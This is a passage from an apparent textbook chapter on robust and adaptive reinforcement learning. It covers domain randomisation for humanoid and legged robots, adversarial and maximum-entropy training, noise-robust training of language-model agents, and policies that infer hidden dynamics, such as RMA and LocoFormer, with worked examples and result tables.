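A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states to list in a table, and its designer may have only recorded data to learn from. The usual method for such data, fitted Q-iteration, trains a neural network Q(s, a) to predict the return after each action. For every recorded transition from s to s′, it computes a target, r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′), and trains the network to match the targets. It then recomputes the targets with the updated network and trains again.

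A robust version needs the worst-case average of the next values, but all the records come from the nominal dynamics. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022) solved this problem for total variation balls in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*. Let V be the value of the next state and ρ the radius, and suppose that the lowest possible value is 0. The worst-case average is then

max_η { (1 − ρ)η − E[max(η − V, 0)] },

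where E is the average under the nominal dynamics and η is a single number. The search over all distributions in the ball becomes a search for one threshold, which the designer can carry out with ordinary data.

We can check the formula on the machine when it runs hard. Its breakdown probability can rise from 0.1 to 0.3, so ρ = 0.2, and the best threshold is η = v, the value of a working machine. The expression in braces is 0.8v if the machine survives and 0.8v − v = −0.2v if it breaks. The machine survives in 90 per cent of the nominal records, so the average is 0.9 × 0.8v − 0.1 × 0.2v = 0.7v. This is the correct worst-case value, although it comes from data in which the machine broke only 10 per cent of the time.

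Robust fitted Q-iteration trains a second network, g(s, a), to find the best threshold for each state and action. It then trains Q on the targets

r + γ[(1 − ρ)g(s, a) − max(g(s, a) − max_{a′} Q(s′, a′), 0)].

The theoretical guarantee requires data that cover the relevant states and actions, and networks flexible enough to represent the values and thresholds. It also assumes a "fail state" that gives no reward and that the agent can never leave, such as when a robot has fallen over or a machine has broken.

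The total variation ball may describe physical changes poorly. In a simulator without randomness, each action leads to one next state. With a slightly heavier payload, the robot ends up in a slightly different place, and the total variation distance between the two outcomes is 1, the largest possible. A ball with ρ = 0.2 therefore excludes even a small change in payload, but includes a 20 per cent chance that the robot falls over at any step. A policy trained this way may still cope with the heavier payload, but the worst-case guarantee does not cover it.

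## Training across many simulated environments

In domain randomisation, the designer trains one policy in many versions of a simulator, each with physical parameters picked at random from stated ranges, and hopes that the real machine behaves like one of them. A heavier payload is easier to describe this way than with a limit on total variation, because a programmer can change the payload's mass directly in the simulator.

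### The procedure

The basic method has four steps:

1. Choose the parameters to vary, such as friction, mass and motor strength.
2. Give each parameter a range, usually with every value in it equally likely.
3. At the start of each training episode, draw a new value for every parameter and run the policy in the resulting simulator.
4. Update the policy to raise its average return over all these episodes, then go back to step 3.

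The aim is to maximise the average of R(π, P_θ) over θ, where θ is the list of drawn values. The policy does not receive θ, so without memory it needs a single way of acting that works tolerably well across the whole range.

*HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used domain randomisation to train walking policies for three humanoid robots. Each policy receives only the latest sensor readings, its own previous action and a steering command. The table gives some of the randomisation ranges for two of the robots, the Unitree G1 and the larger Boston Dynamics Atlas R1.

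| Parameter | Unitree G1 | Atlas R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Static friction of the feet | 0.6 to 1.3 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Sliding friction of the feet | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Mass | Each body part, 90 to 115% of nominal | Torso, up to 8 kg more or less |
| Torso's centre of mass, forwards or backwards | Up to 2.5 cm | Up to 10 cm |
| Torso's centre of mass, sideways or vertically | Up to 5 cm | Up to 10 cm |
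| Error in the ankle's zero position | Up to 0.03 radians (1.7°) | Not varied |
| Sudden push, as a change in speed along each horizontal axis | Up to 0.3 m/s | Up to 0.5 m/s |
| Height of points on the ground | Up to 2.5 cm up or down | Flat |

Some of the differences come from the machines. For example, the ankle linkage of the Atlas R1 sticks before it starts to move, so Zhang and colleagues also varied the friction in that joint.

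Designers can randomise a robot's sensor readings and their timing, as well as how it moves. In *Remember Where You Walk*, Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 to explore mazes. They varied the robot's mass, motor strength and foot size, as well as ground friction and gravity. They also delayed its commands, delayed its terrain-height readings by up to 60 milliseconds, and shifted its position estimate by up to 20 cm.

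When so many parameters vary independently, training hardly ever includes the worst combinations, so they have almost no effect on the average.

Both groups ran their policies on real robots without further training. When told to walk at 2 m/s, the Atlas R1 missed that speed by 0.13 m/s in simulation and 0.20 m/s on hardware. Zhang and colleagues report that for most commands the two errors differed by no more than 0.05 m/s. Exceptions included a slow walk on a third robot, the Atlas D1, where the error rose from 0.03 to 0.20 m/s. All of their comparisons used randomisation, so the results don't show how much it contributed. The Go2 explored a real outdoor maze, but it followed a more repetitive path than in simulation and sometimes cut corners or touched the walls.

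### Choosing the ranges

The one-variable loop from the discussion of robust control shows what happens when the ranges are too narrow or too wide. The error follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + bu(t), plus an independent random disturbance at every step, and the controller applies u = −kx. Suppose the designer doesn't know b, draws it uniformly from a range in each training episode, and picks the k with the lowest average squared error.

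| Range of b in training | Best k on average | Extra squared error if b is really 1 | Values of b with a stable loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.20 | 0% | 0.17 to 1.84 |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.89 | 11% | 0.22 to 2.47 |
| 0.5 to 4 | 0.50 | 96% | 0.40 to 4.40 |
| 0.25 to 5 | None | – | – |

The narrowest range gives the best performance if b is 1, but the loop is unstable if the real b is 2. The range from 0.5 to 4 avoids this by making the controller correct more weakly, so with b = 1 it removes only 30 per cent of the error at each step. With the widest range, training fails because no fixed k stabilises the loop for every b. In a simulator with finite episodes, the runs in which the error diverges would dominate the average, and the result would depend mostly on episode length.

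Training over a modest range around the right value adds very little error. If b averages 1 with a small standard deviation s, the best k is roughly 1.2/(1 + s²), so a spread of 10 per cent lowers k by 1 per cent. If b is exactly 1, this adds about 0.01 per cent to the squared error. When measurements are this precise, domain randomisation gives nearly the same controller as treating the estimate as exact, and the arguments for trusting a good estimate apply to both.

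How often each value occurs in training also matters. Eysenbach (2021), in *Maximum entropy RL (provably) solves some robust RL problems*, an article for general readers, notes that changing the mix of easy and hard environments changes a policy's average performance but not its worst-case performance. For example, the robot without a probe must cross the floor fast or slowly without knowing whether it is wet. The break-even point is 20 per cent, so the robot learns to go fast if the floor is wet in 10 per cent of training episodes and slowly if it is wet in 30 per cent. A designer who makes wet floors more common in training to prepare the robot for them may therefore change how it crosses every floor, including dry ones.

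Training over ranges of simulated conditions cannot help with a condition the designer never thought to vary. When Zhang and colleagues first ran their final policy on the Unitree G1, it held the robot's ankles too stiffly. This had caused no trouble in simulation, where the ground was flat, but the real robot often stumbled because its feet could not give way when they landed at unusual angles.

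They addressed this by making the simulated ground uneven. They gave each point on a grid with 10 cm spacing a random height, up to 2.5 cm above or below the nominal level, and joined the points into a surface. The slope between neighbouring points is therefore typically about 9 degrees and never more than 27. Training then covered many more ankle angles and kinds of impact. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced the problem, but they don't give the number of stumbles before and after.

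The rough ground could also have spoiled the human-like gait the project aimed for. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy to imitate recorded human movement on flat ground, and added the roughness only halfway through its training. The policy that runs on the robot then learned from this teacher.

Removing an unreliable input is sometimes simpler than randomising it. Outdoors, the G1's estimate of its own speed can become noisy and drift, so Zhang and colleagues trained another version of the policy that does not use it. That version follows speed commands less accurately but keeps the robot stable.

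### Widening the ranges during training

Many designers begin training in easy conditions and make them harder as the policy improves, because a policy that has not yet learned to walk gains little from practising on ice.

A well-known early example is the five-fingered robot hand that OpenAI used to solve a Rubik's cube in 2019. Its control policy and the vision system that tracked the cube were trained entirely in simulation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) introduced automatic domain randomisation, an algorithm that keeps generating more difficult distributions of environments. They report that it greatly improved transfer from simulation to the real hand, and that policies with memory showed signs of adapting during use. They credit the result to both the algorithm and a purpose-built robot platform, so the hand's success can't be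 attributed to randomisation alone.

A simple way to automate the widening is to test the policy at the ends of each range and move an end outward whenever the policy does well enough there. In the loop above, the designer might start with b = 1 and require the error to shrink by at least 28 per cent per step. If the training always balances the two ends of the range, the widening stops when the largest b is four times the smallest, or seven times if a shrinkage of 10 per cent is enough.

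The designer must now choose the required performance instead of guessing the widest range that the policy can handle. They still do not know whether the real b lies inside the final range.

The same approach works for task difficulty. Magnus and colleagues started the Go2 in open spaces and added walls as it improved. They raised the difficulty when the robot covered 80 per cent of a maze with goals to follow, or 60 per cent without, and lowered it after poor runs. They found this necessary because rewards for exploring do not help a robot that cannot yet walk.

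### Training on the hardest environments

A policy with a good average return across simulated environments can still fail badly in a few of them. To reduce such failures, EPOpt, an algorithm that Rajeswaran and colleagues published in 2016, runs the policy in many randomly drawn simulators and updates it using only the episodes with the lowest returns, such as the worst tenth. This approximately maximises the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over that worst fraction.

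For the loop with b between 0.5 and 2, training on average performance gives k = 0.89, and the controller does worst when b is small. Concentrating on those episodes raises k towards 0.96, the value that gives the best worst-case performance. Keeping only the worst tenth of episodes means that the same amount of training data takes ten times as much simulation. Like the worst-case criterion, the method has trouble with environments where no policy can succeed. If a tenth of the simulated floors are flooded, the worst tenth contains only flooded floors, and the robot learns nothing about crossing the dry ones.

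Random sampling can take a long time to reveal a policy's weak points. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which a second policy learns to find them. This adversary applies forces to the simulated robot, and its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. The two policies take turns training, with one held fixed while the other learns. The limit on the forces acts as the uncertainty set. If the limit is too low, the robot learns little about disturbances. If it is so high that the adversary can knock the robot over no matter what the robot does, the robot learns nothing useful.

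Training two policies against each other may never converge. In the earlier example of the courier and the thief, the thief can set the north road's chance of success, p, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If the courier goes south, the thief's best reply is p = 0.9. The courier then does better by going north, the thief replies with p = 0.1, and the courier goes back to going south. They can repeat this cycle forever without finding the coin toss that protects the courier best.

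The problem remains with smaller steps. Let the courier go south with probability 0.5 + u, and let p = 0.5 + v. The chance of reaching the customer is then 0.5 − 2uv. If both players follow the gradient of this expression at the same time with step size h, the courier changes u by −2hv and the thief changes v by 2hu. Each round multiplies u² + v² by 1 + 4h², so the point (u, v) spirals away from (0, 0), where both players choose by coin toss. With h = 0.05, its distance from (0, 0) grows by 65 per cent in 100 rounds.

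One remedy for simple games is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past choices. In this game, the averages approach the coin toss even though the choices keep switching. For large neural networks, Eysenbach says robust methods of this kind are often hard to implement, with many extra settings to tune.

Training against an adversary also prepares a policy only for the kinds of change the adversary can cause. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021) makes this objection to earlier adversarial training, which required the designer to specify the disturbances in advance. The paper proposes an adversarial version of soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and reports that in simulation it produced policies more robust to several changes at once, including changes in friction and body mass.

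### Acting as randomly as the task allows

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning methods, such as soft actor-critic, may make a policy more robust without an adversary or randomised physics. At each step, they add a bonus αH to the reward, where H is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's choice of action and α scales the bonus. A policy trained this way keeps using several solutions, and its own random actions give it practice at recovering from disturbances.

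In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) begin their proof with changes in reward. In one of their examples, the policy chooses once between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. With α = 1, the maximum-entropy policy picks each action with probability proportional to e raised to its reward, so it picks the better one 73 per cent of the time.

Suppose an adversary can replace the rewards with any values a and b for which e^(2−a) + e^(1−b) is at most 2. The original rewards are exactly at this limit, so the adversary can lower one only by raising the other.

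| Policy | Average with the original rewards | Worst-case average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the better action | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Better action 73% of the time | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Coin toss | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The maximum-entropy policy has the best worst-case average, though it gives up 0.27 when the environment does not change. For this set, the worst-case average equals the ordinary average plus the entropy minus a constant, so a policy that maximises the ordinary average plus the entropy also maximises the worst-case average.

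Their result for dynamics is weaker. Let J(π; p, r) be the expected total reward plus entropy for policy π, with dynamics p and reward r, over an episode of T steps. Under their assumptions, for every p̃ in a certain set around the training dynamics p,

J(π; p̃, r) ≥ exp(J(π; p, r̄) + log T), where r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′ | s, a).

A designer who wants a guarantee for the reward r must therefore train on a different, more pessimistic reward, r̄. Taking the logarithm penalises very low rewards heavily and requires every reward to be positive. The term H(s′ | s, a) is the entropy of the next state, which the designer can calculate only with a good model of the dynamics. If the dynamics are equally random everywhere, this term is constant and the designer can leave it out.

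The adversary can change the dynamics only by a limited total amount, through large changes in a few states or small changes in many. Eysenbach and Levine show that this limit is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so raising α enlarges the set of dynamics the adversary can choose. But this set differs from the Kullback-Leibler balls and H-infinity limits that other methods use, and they warn that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust in those senses. The inequality also gives only a lower bound, so maximising that bound need not give the most robust policy.

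Their simulated experiments suggest a limited benefit. In one task, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search program moved the hole to wherever each policy did worst. Both an ordinary policy and a maximum-entropy policy always succeeded when the hole moved by up to 1 cm. At 2 cm, according to Eysenbach, the ordinary policy almost never succeeded, while the maximum-entropy policy succeeded in 95 per cent of trials. Both failed with larger movements. In another task, the researchers displaced a puck while a robot was pushing it, and only the policy with the largest entropy bonus coped with the larger displacements.

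Adding the same noise everywhere does not have this effect. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy policy acted predictably while passing penalized obstacles and more randomly once it was clear of them. It often got around a new obstacle later in the route. An ordinary policy with added noise could also get around the new obstacle, but it strayed into the penalized areas on the way.

### Language-model agents in noisy environments

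For language-model agents, researchers can vary the behaviour of users and tools instead of physical properties such as friction and mass. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Act under Noise* with a method called NoisyAgent, which they applied to Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Their simulated users could be vague, change their minds or add irrelevant details. The tools could return errors, incomplete answers or false information, or bury the answer in unnecessary text. They kept the underlying task the same so that the noise would not make it impossible.

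The model made 64 attempts at each task, at first without noise. When its success rate with noise came within 5 percentage points of its rate without noise, the researchers made the noise more severe and applied it to more of the attempts, up to half. This resembles the automatic widening of physical ranges, with a small performance gap triggering each increase.

The learning algorithm reinforces attempts that do better than the average for the same task. If noisy and clean attempts shared one average, a clean attempt could be reinforced just because its conditions were easier. Chen and colleagues therefore computed separate averages for noisy and clean attempts.

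The table compares the smaller model trained with NoisyAgent to the same model trained with GSPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm NoisyAgent builds on. Each score is the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over four runs.

| Type of task | GSPO, noisy test | NoisyAgent, noisy test | GSPO, clean test | NoisyAgent, clean test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail | 31.8 | 36.4 | 46.5 | 47.6 |
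| Airline | 32.5 | 38.0 | 37.5 | 40.0 |
| Telecom | 34.4 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Food delivery | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 22.3 |
| In-store services | 15.0 | 16.3 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Travel | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

NoisyAgent scored higher in every row, and its lead was larger in most of the noisy tests than in the clean ones. With the larger model, it scored 2 to 7 points higher than GSPO in the noisy tests. Some of the differences are small. The in-store scores differ by multiples of 0.25 points, which is consistent with 100 tasks and four attempts at each, so the in-store gain of 1.25 points amounts to about five more successes in 400 attempts.

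On the noisy food-delivery test, the smaller model did best when only some of its training attempts were noisy. It scored 11.8 without reinforcement learning, 16.0 after training without noise, and 13.3 after training with noise in every attempt. Mixing clean and noisy attempts at a fixed level of difficulty gave 20.0, and raising the difficulty gradually gave 21.5. Noise in every attempt also hurt the model on the clean test, where it scored 14.8, compared with 21.3 after training without noise.

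These tests provide less evidence about other kinds of disturbance. The noisy benchmark, AgentNoiseBench, sorts disturbances into user noise and tool noise, as the training method does, and several researchers helped create both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real noise can be more complex and change over time, and that they trained mainly in synthetic environments. Their training disturbances do not include, for example, a tool that silently starts to do a different job.

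## Policies that infer hidden conditions from recent experience

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many environments, but a policy without memory must use the same strategy in all of them. A policy with a record of its recent actions and their results can estimate which environment it is in and act accordingly. It can therefore adapt during use even if the weights of its neural network stay fixed.

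### The belief as part of the state

In Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's hidden-parameter MDP, the model behind the earlier bat example, the dynamics T(s′ | s, a, θ) depend on a fixed hidden parameter θ. The agent knows which quantity is hidden but not its value. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (Murillo-González and Liu, 2025) uses a generalised version for a ground vehicle on rough terrain. In this version, the hidden parameter can also affect the reward and change during an episode.

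A Bayes-adaptive MDP turns the hidden-parameter problem into an ordinary MDP by making the agent's belief part of the state. Let b(θ) be the probability that the agent assigns to each value of θ. After action a in state s, the next state s′ has probability

Σ_θ b(θ) T(s′ | s, a, θ),

and Bayes' rule gives the new belief,

b′(θ) = b(θ) T(s′ | s, a, θ) / Σ_φ b(φ) T(s′ | s, a, φ).

Both depend only on s, b and a, so the pair (s, b) has the Markov property and its dynamics contain no unknown quantity. If the prior is correct, the best policy for this MDP has the highest average return that any agent can reach without being told θ. The policy also accounts for the information that actions provide, because this information changes b, which affects later decisions.

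### Three slips

Suppose a robot walks on floors that are either grippy or slippery, and one floor in ten is slippery. Its feet slip on 10 per cent of steps on a grippy floor and 60 per cent on a slippery one. When it takes a fast step, it earns a reward of 10 if its foot holds and loses 10 if it slips, so fast steps average 8 on a grippy floor and −2 on a slippery one. When it steps carefully, its feet slip just as often, but it keeps its balance and always earns 3.

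A slip is six times as likely on a slippery floor, so each slip multiplies the odds that the floor is slippery by 6. The odds start at 1 to 9, and three slips in a row raise them to 6 to 9, then 36 to 9, then 216 to 9.

| Slips so far | Probability that the floor is slippery | Average for a fast step | Average for a careful step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 4 | 3 |
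| 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.96 | −1.6 | 3 |

The robot should keep walking fast after the first slip and switch to careful steps after the second. The best policy without memory walks fast on every floor, which loses 2 per step while the robot is on a slippery one.

In this example, the robot learns equally from both gaits, so it only has to pick the one that earns more now. Suppose instead that careful steps never slip, so the robot learns nothing from them, and that it puts the probability of a slippery floor at 0.6. A fast step then earns only 2 on average. But if the foot holds, which happens 60 per cent of the time, the probability of a slippery floor drops to 0.4 and each further fast step earns 4 on average. With three steps left, trying one fast step and then choosing a gait earns 9.2 on average, compared with 9 for three careful steps. With two steps left, trying a fast step first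 earns less on average than taking two careful steps.

### The cost of an exact solution

If b is the probability that the floor is slippery, the average reward for the next step is 8 − 10b with the fast gait and 3 with the careful one. Plotted against b, these are two straight lines, and the best gait is the one whose line is higher. Over a longer period, a plan must specify a gait for every possible sequence of slips, but each plan's average return is still a straight line in b. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent that is unsure of both its state and which shift has altered the dynamics, so the same planning methods can still be used.

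Planning is difficult because the number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of steps. With two gaits and two outcomes per step, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two steps, 128 for three and more than 2 billion for five. A program can discard most of them, but no known method avoids rapid growth in general. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) studies problems in which each episode secretly uses one of M possible MDPs. It cites a proof that exact planning for these problems is PSPACE-hard, even if the planner knows all M MDPs. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input. A common approximation calculates values only at a grid of beliefs, but its running time grows exponentially with M.

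When θ can take any value in a range, even updating the belief is difficult, because Bayes' rule requires an integral over all the values. Perez, Such and Karaletsos (2018), in *Efficient transfer learning and online adaptation with latent variable models*, approximated the belief with a normal distribution and adjusted its mean and spread after every step. They could then discard old data, since the latest distribution summarised it.

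### Networks with memory

A neural network can learn to keep such a summary without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it. In the example with three slips, the summary can be a single number that starts at −2.2, the logarithm of the initial odds. Every slip adds 1.8, every firm step subtracts 0.8, and the robot walks carefully whenever the number is above zero. A recurrent network, which carries some numbers from each step to the next, can easily represent this rule. If the network trains on floors drawn in the right proportions, the rule also earns the highest average return, so training rewards the network for learning it.

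RL², a method that Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a recurrent network in this way on many randomly drawn environments. The network receives its previous action and reward as well as the current state. It keeps its memory between episodes in the same environment, and training maximises the total reward over these episodes. A poor first episode can therefore be worthwhile if the network learns something from it that improves later ones. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because the training produces a policy that learns during use.

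VariBAD (Zintgraf et al., 2020) keeps the belief about hidden conditions separate from the policy. One network turns the history into a distribution over a short latent vector, and learns to do this by predicting states and rewards. The policy receives this distribution together with the state, as in a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In a simulator, a program can read the hidden parameters directly, so a network can learn to infer them from examples with known answers. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, used this idea to train a walking policy for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. The robot had no camera, so it had to judge the ground from its joint angles, joint speeds, tilt and foot contacts. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), works as follows:

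1. The simulator provides 17 numbers that the real robot could not measure. They describe the payload and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the height of the ground.
2. A network called the encoder compresses the 17 numbers into a code of 8. A second network, the base policy, receives the code, the robot's state and its previous action, and chooses target positions for the joints. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together. They act as a teacher that knows the hidden conditions.
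3. A third network, the adaptation module, is the student. It receives the last half second of states and actions and learns to reproduce the teacher's code, with the true code from the simulator as the correct answer.
4. On the robot, the adaptation module replaces the encoder. It updates the code 10 times a second, and the base policy acts 100 times a second with the latest code.

In step 3, the robot has to walk using the student's estimates while it gathers training data. If it used the true code, it would nearly always walk well, and the data would never include the stumbles that the student's mistakes cause. The simulator still supplies the true code as the training target, however badly the robot walks.

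Kumar and colleagues trained the student on the code so that it would not have to separate parameters that have the same effect, like the tank's heater and volume of water. The simulation tests supported this choice. The test conditions went slightly beyond the training ranges (for example, payloads of up to 7 kg instead of 6), and the hidden parameters changed about once a second.

| Policy | Success rate |
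| --- | --- |
| Base policy with the true code | 76.2% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation, with no estimate of the parameters | 62.4% |
| Policy with estimates of the parameters themselves | 56.5% |
| Base policy without the adaptation module | 52.1% |

RMA closed about four fifths of the gap between domain randomisation and a policy that knew the true code. A method that searched for a good code by trial and error in the test environment succeeded only 41.7 per cent of the time, because the conditions changed faster than it could search.

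In 2021, the real robot, with plastic wrapped around its feet, crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90 per cent of runs. When it began to slip, two of the eight numbers in the code changed and stayed changed while the surface remained slippery. The robot carried up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest payload in training, and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of trials, although its training had included no steps. Larger disturbances, such as a sudden drop or rocks that caught several legs, sometimes made it fall.

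The real-robot tests are weaker evidence about the value of adaptation than the simulation results. Each indoor comparison had five trials or fewer. To avoid damaging the robot, Kumar and colleagues compared RMA only with the manufacturer's controller and with the base policy alone. The base policy had learned to depend on the code, so in simulation it did worse than a policy trained without one. They did not test that stronger policy on the real robot.

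*Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) extended the method to two-legged robots and added one more training stage. The base policy had trained only with the true code, but the adaptation module's estimates of that code are never perfect. The new stage froze the finished module and trained the base policy further with its estimates, so that the policy could learn to tolerate their errors.

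### Longer memories

A policy can detect a slippery floor from half a second of experience, but may need longer to learn how an unfamiliar body moves. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, and can retain information for up to about 18 seconds. Each layer looks back at most about 5 seconds, so older information survives only if one layer passes it to the next.

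As in RL², the policy keeps its memory after a fall. Each training run gives the policy a random amount of practice time before a final attempt, so it can learn from early failures. The table shows how far simulated robots moved towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. LocoFormer was not trained on any of the ten robots. The TRON1 is a two-legged robot without ankle joints.

| Policy | Average for ten robots | TRON1 |
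| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate policy trained on each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer without practice | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Transformer with a short memory and a description of the robot's body | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |

The recurrent network also had memory, so memory alone does not explain the result. The practice helped most on the TRON1, which falls so quickly that a single attempt gives the policy little to learn from.

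Liu and colleagues also demonstrated LocoFormer on real robots. After they locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight and walked on three legs within 2 to 3 seconds. When they cut off another robot's lower legs, it stepped in place at first and later learned to walk with large swings of its thighs. This took 7 to 8 seconds according to the paper's text, but tens of seconds according to a caption. The policy had not encountered either kind of damage in training. However, Liu and colleagues did not report success rates for these demonstrations, and training the policy took about 500 times as much computation as training one for a single robot.

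A longer memory may also contain more outdated evidence. Murillo-González and Liu address this by continually testing whether the pattern of a vehicle's movements has changed. When it has, their method identifies the new situation and gives the vehicle's dynamics model a label for it. The method needs no simulator with known parameters, because the patterns come from the vehicle's own sensors.

### Codes learned from outcomes

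RMA's student learns to reproduce a code for parameters that the designer chose in advance. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead train an encoder on the effects of those parameters. The encoder learns to turn a short history of states and actions into a code that helps another network predict the next state. Training also pulls together the codes of histories from the same physical settings and pushes apart those from different settings. This requires a record of which histories shared the same settings, but the encoder never receives the values.

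They tested the method on four standard simulated robots. The Hopper has one leg, the Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and the Ant has four. The table gives the average reward in normal conditions, when physical parameters changed by up to 10 per cent every 200 steps, and after one motor stopped working. The figures for the failed motor count only the reward earned after the failure.

| Robot | Condition | Domain randomisation | RMA | Xu and colleagues' method |
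| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | Normal | 3,011 | 3,102 | 3,434 |
| Hopper | Changing | 2,701 | 3,089 | 3,294 |
| Hopper | Failed motor | 182 | 394 | 596 |
| Walker2d | Normal | 4,696 | 4,139 | 5,320 |
| Walker2d | Changing | 3,351 | 4,062 | 5,293 |
| Walker2d | Failed motor | 739 | 292 | 952 |
| HalfCheetah | Normal | 5,753 | 9,281 | 8,022 |
| HalfCheetah | Changing | 5,769 | 9,121 | 7,849 |
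| HalfCheetah | Failed motor | 1,593 | 2,862 | 2,071 |
| Ant | Normal | 3,909 | 1,033 | 4,804 |
| Ant | Changing | 2,044 | 623 | 3,462 |
| Ant | Failed motor | 1,533 | 72 | 1,003 |

Xu and colleagues argue that RMA handles changes badly because a history that spans a change contains conflicting evidence. The results in the table support this only to a limited extent. On the first three robots, changing the parameters reduced the reward of both adaptive methods by less than 5 per cent. RMA did very badly on the Ant when conditions changed, but it already did badly there under normal conditions. The comparison with domain randomisation is clearer, because that policy, which has no estimate to update, lost 10 per cent of its normal reward on the Hopper, 29 per cent on the Walker2d and 48 per cent on the Ant.

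The new method did best on three of the four robots in normal and changing conditions, but RMA did better on the HalfCheetah. Xu and colleagues suggest that keeping similar histories close together may suppress the quick reactions this robot needs. On the Ant with a failed motor, plain domain randomisation beat both adaptive methods. The comparison with RMA on the Walker2d in normal conditions is uncertain because the paper reports two figures for RMA, 4,139 in the table and 4,930 in the text.

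Xu and colleagues got their best results with a history of 50 steps. Ten steps contained too little evidence, and 70 diluted the most recent part. LocoFormer's much longer memory is consistent with this because its policy has to learn about a whole body and can pick out the relevant moments, whereas Xu and colleagues compressed every history into a fixed-size summary.

### Conditions outside the training set

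A belief assigns probability only to the possibilities it includes. Suppose the floor in the earlier example is grippy but a worn foot pad, which the belief doesn't include, makes the robot slip. After three slips, the robot would still assign a 96 per cent probability to the floor being slippery. This mistake does no harm if careful steps also work with a worn pad.

Learned codes sometimes benefit from the same effect. Xu and colleagues trained an encoder with varying mass but fixed joint damping, then tested it at several damping levels. The encoder arranged these levels in the correct order, probably because damping resists motion much as extra mass does. This did not work when the new parameter had a much stronger effect than those varied in training. Doubling the Hopper's mass after training with mass fixed cut their method's reward from 3,434 to 1,349 and RMA's from 3,102 to 563. RMA's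 teacher, which received the true parameters, still scored 2,747, so most of RMA's loss seems to have come from a bad estimate rather than a physical limit on the robot.

Perez and colleagues found a similar limit when they tilted the direction of gravity for a simulated HalfCheetah, as if it were running on a slope. They trained it on tilts of up to 12 degrees. Inferring the tilt helped when it changed from −6 to 6 degrees halfway through an episode, but at 15 degrees their method was not significantly better than one that inferred nothing.

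### Conditions that ordinary behaviour does not reveal

A policy can also fail under conditions that its training covered. For example, a robot that has inferred that the floor is slippery may walk so carefully that it wouldn't slip whether the floor was wet or dry. Its steps then provide no further evidence about the floor, so it keeps walking carefully after the floor dries.

Training with a teacher can make this worse, because a teacher that receives the hidden condition as input gains nothing by investigating it. In the earlier example, a robot could give up 1 unit of reward to probe a floor before crossing. A teacher that receives the floor's condition never probes. A student trained only to recover the teacher's information from ordinary behaviour will not probe either, so it averages at most 7 instead of 8.4. A policy trained as in RL² could learn to probe, because it is trained to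 maximise its own total return.

RMA avoids most of this problem because it can infer friction and payload from normal walking. It is best suited to tasks where the agent's normal actions provide the information it needs.

### Learning when nobody reveals the environment

Kwon and colleagues proved that learning can be extremely slow without a simulator to supply the answers. In their setting, each episode uses one of M hidden MDPs with S states and A actions, and the agent starts without knowing any of them. They showed that for some problems of this kind, finding a policy within ε of the best takes at least about

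(SA/M)^M / ε²

episodes. With SA = 100, the first factor is 2,500 for two hidden environments, about 37,000 for three and 3.2 million for five.

Their proof uses a problem like a combination lock. In one of the environments, a single sequence of M actions earns a reward of 1. The construction hides partial progress, so the agent learns nothing from a wrong sequence about which other sequence to try. Since the agent never learns which environment it was in, it cannot study the environments one at a time.

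The bound describes the worst case, and Kwon and colleagues found conditions that make learning much easier. If the agent is told after each episode which environment it was in, it can sort its data by environment, and the number of episodes it needs no longer grows exponentially with M. A simulator can always provide this information, so the bound matters most for agents that learn from real machines, patients or users whose differences nobody has recorded.

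Learning is also easier if the environments differ by at least some amount δ for every action in every state, and the agent begins with a fairly accurate model of each environment. It can then usually identify the environment by the end of an episode. This guarantee requires an episode length proportional to 1/δ⁴, so halving δ makes the required episode 16 times as long. In a simulation with seven environments, an agent that had to infer the environment did as well as one that was told afterwards which environment it had been in, provided its initial models were good. With random initial models, it settled on a worse policy.

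### Whether low regret requires a causal model

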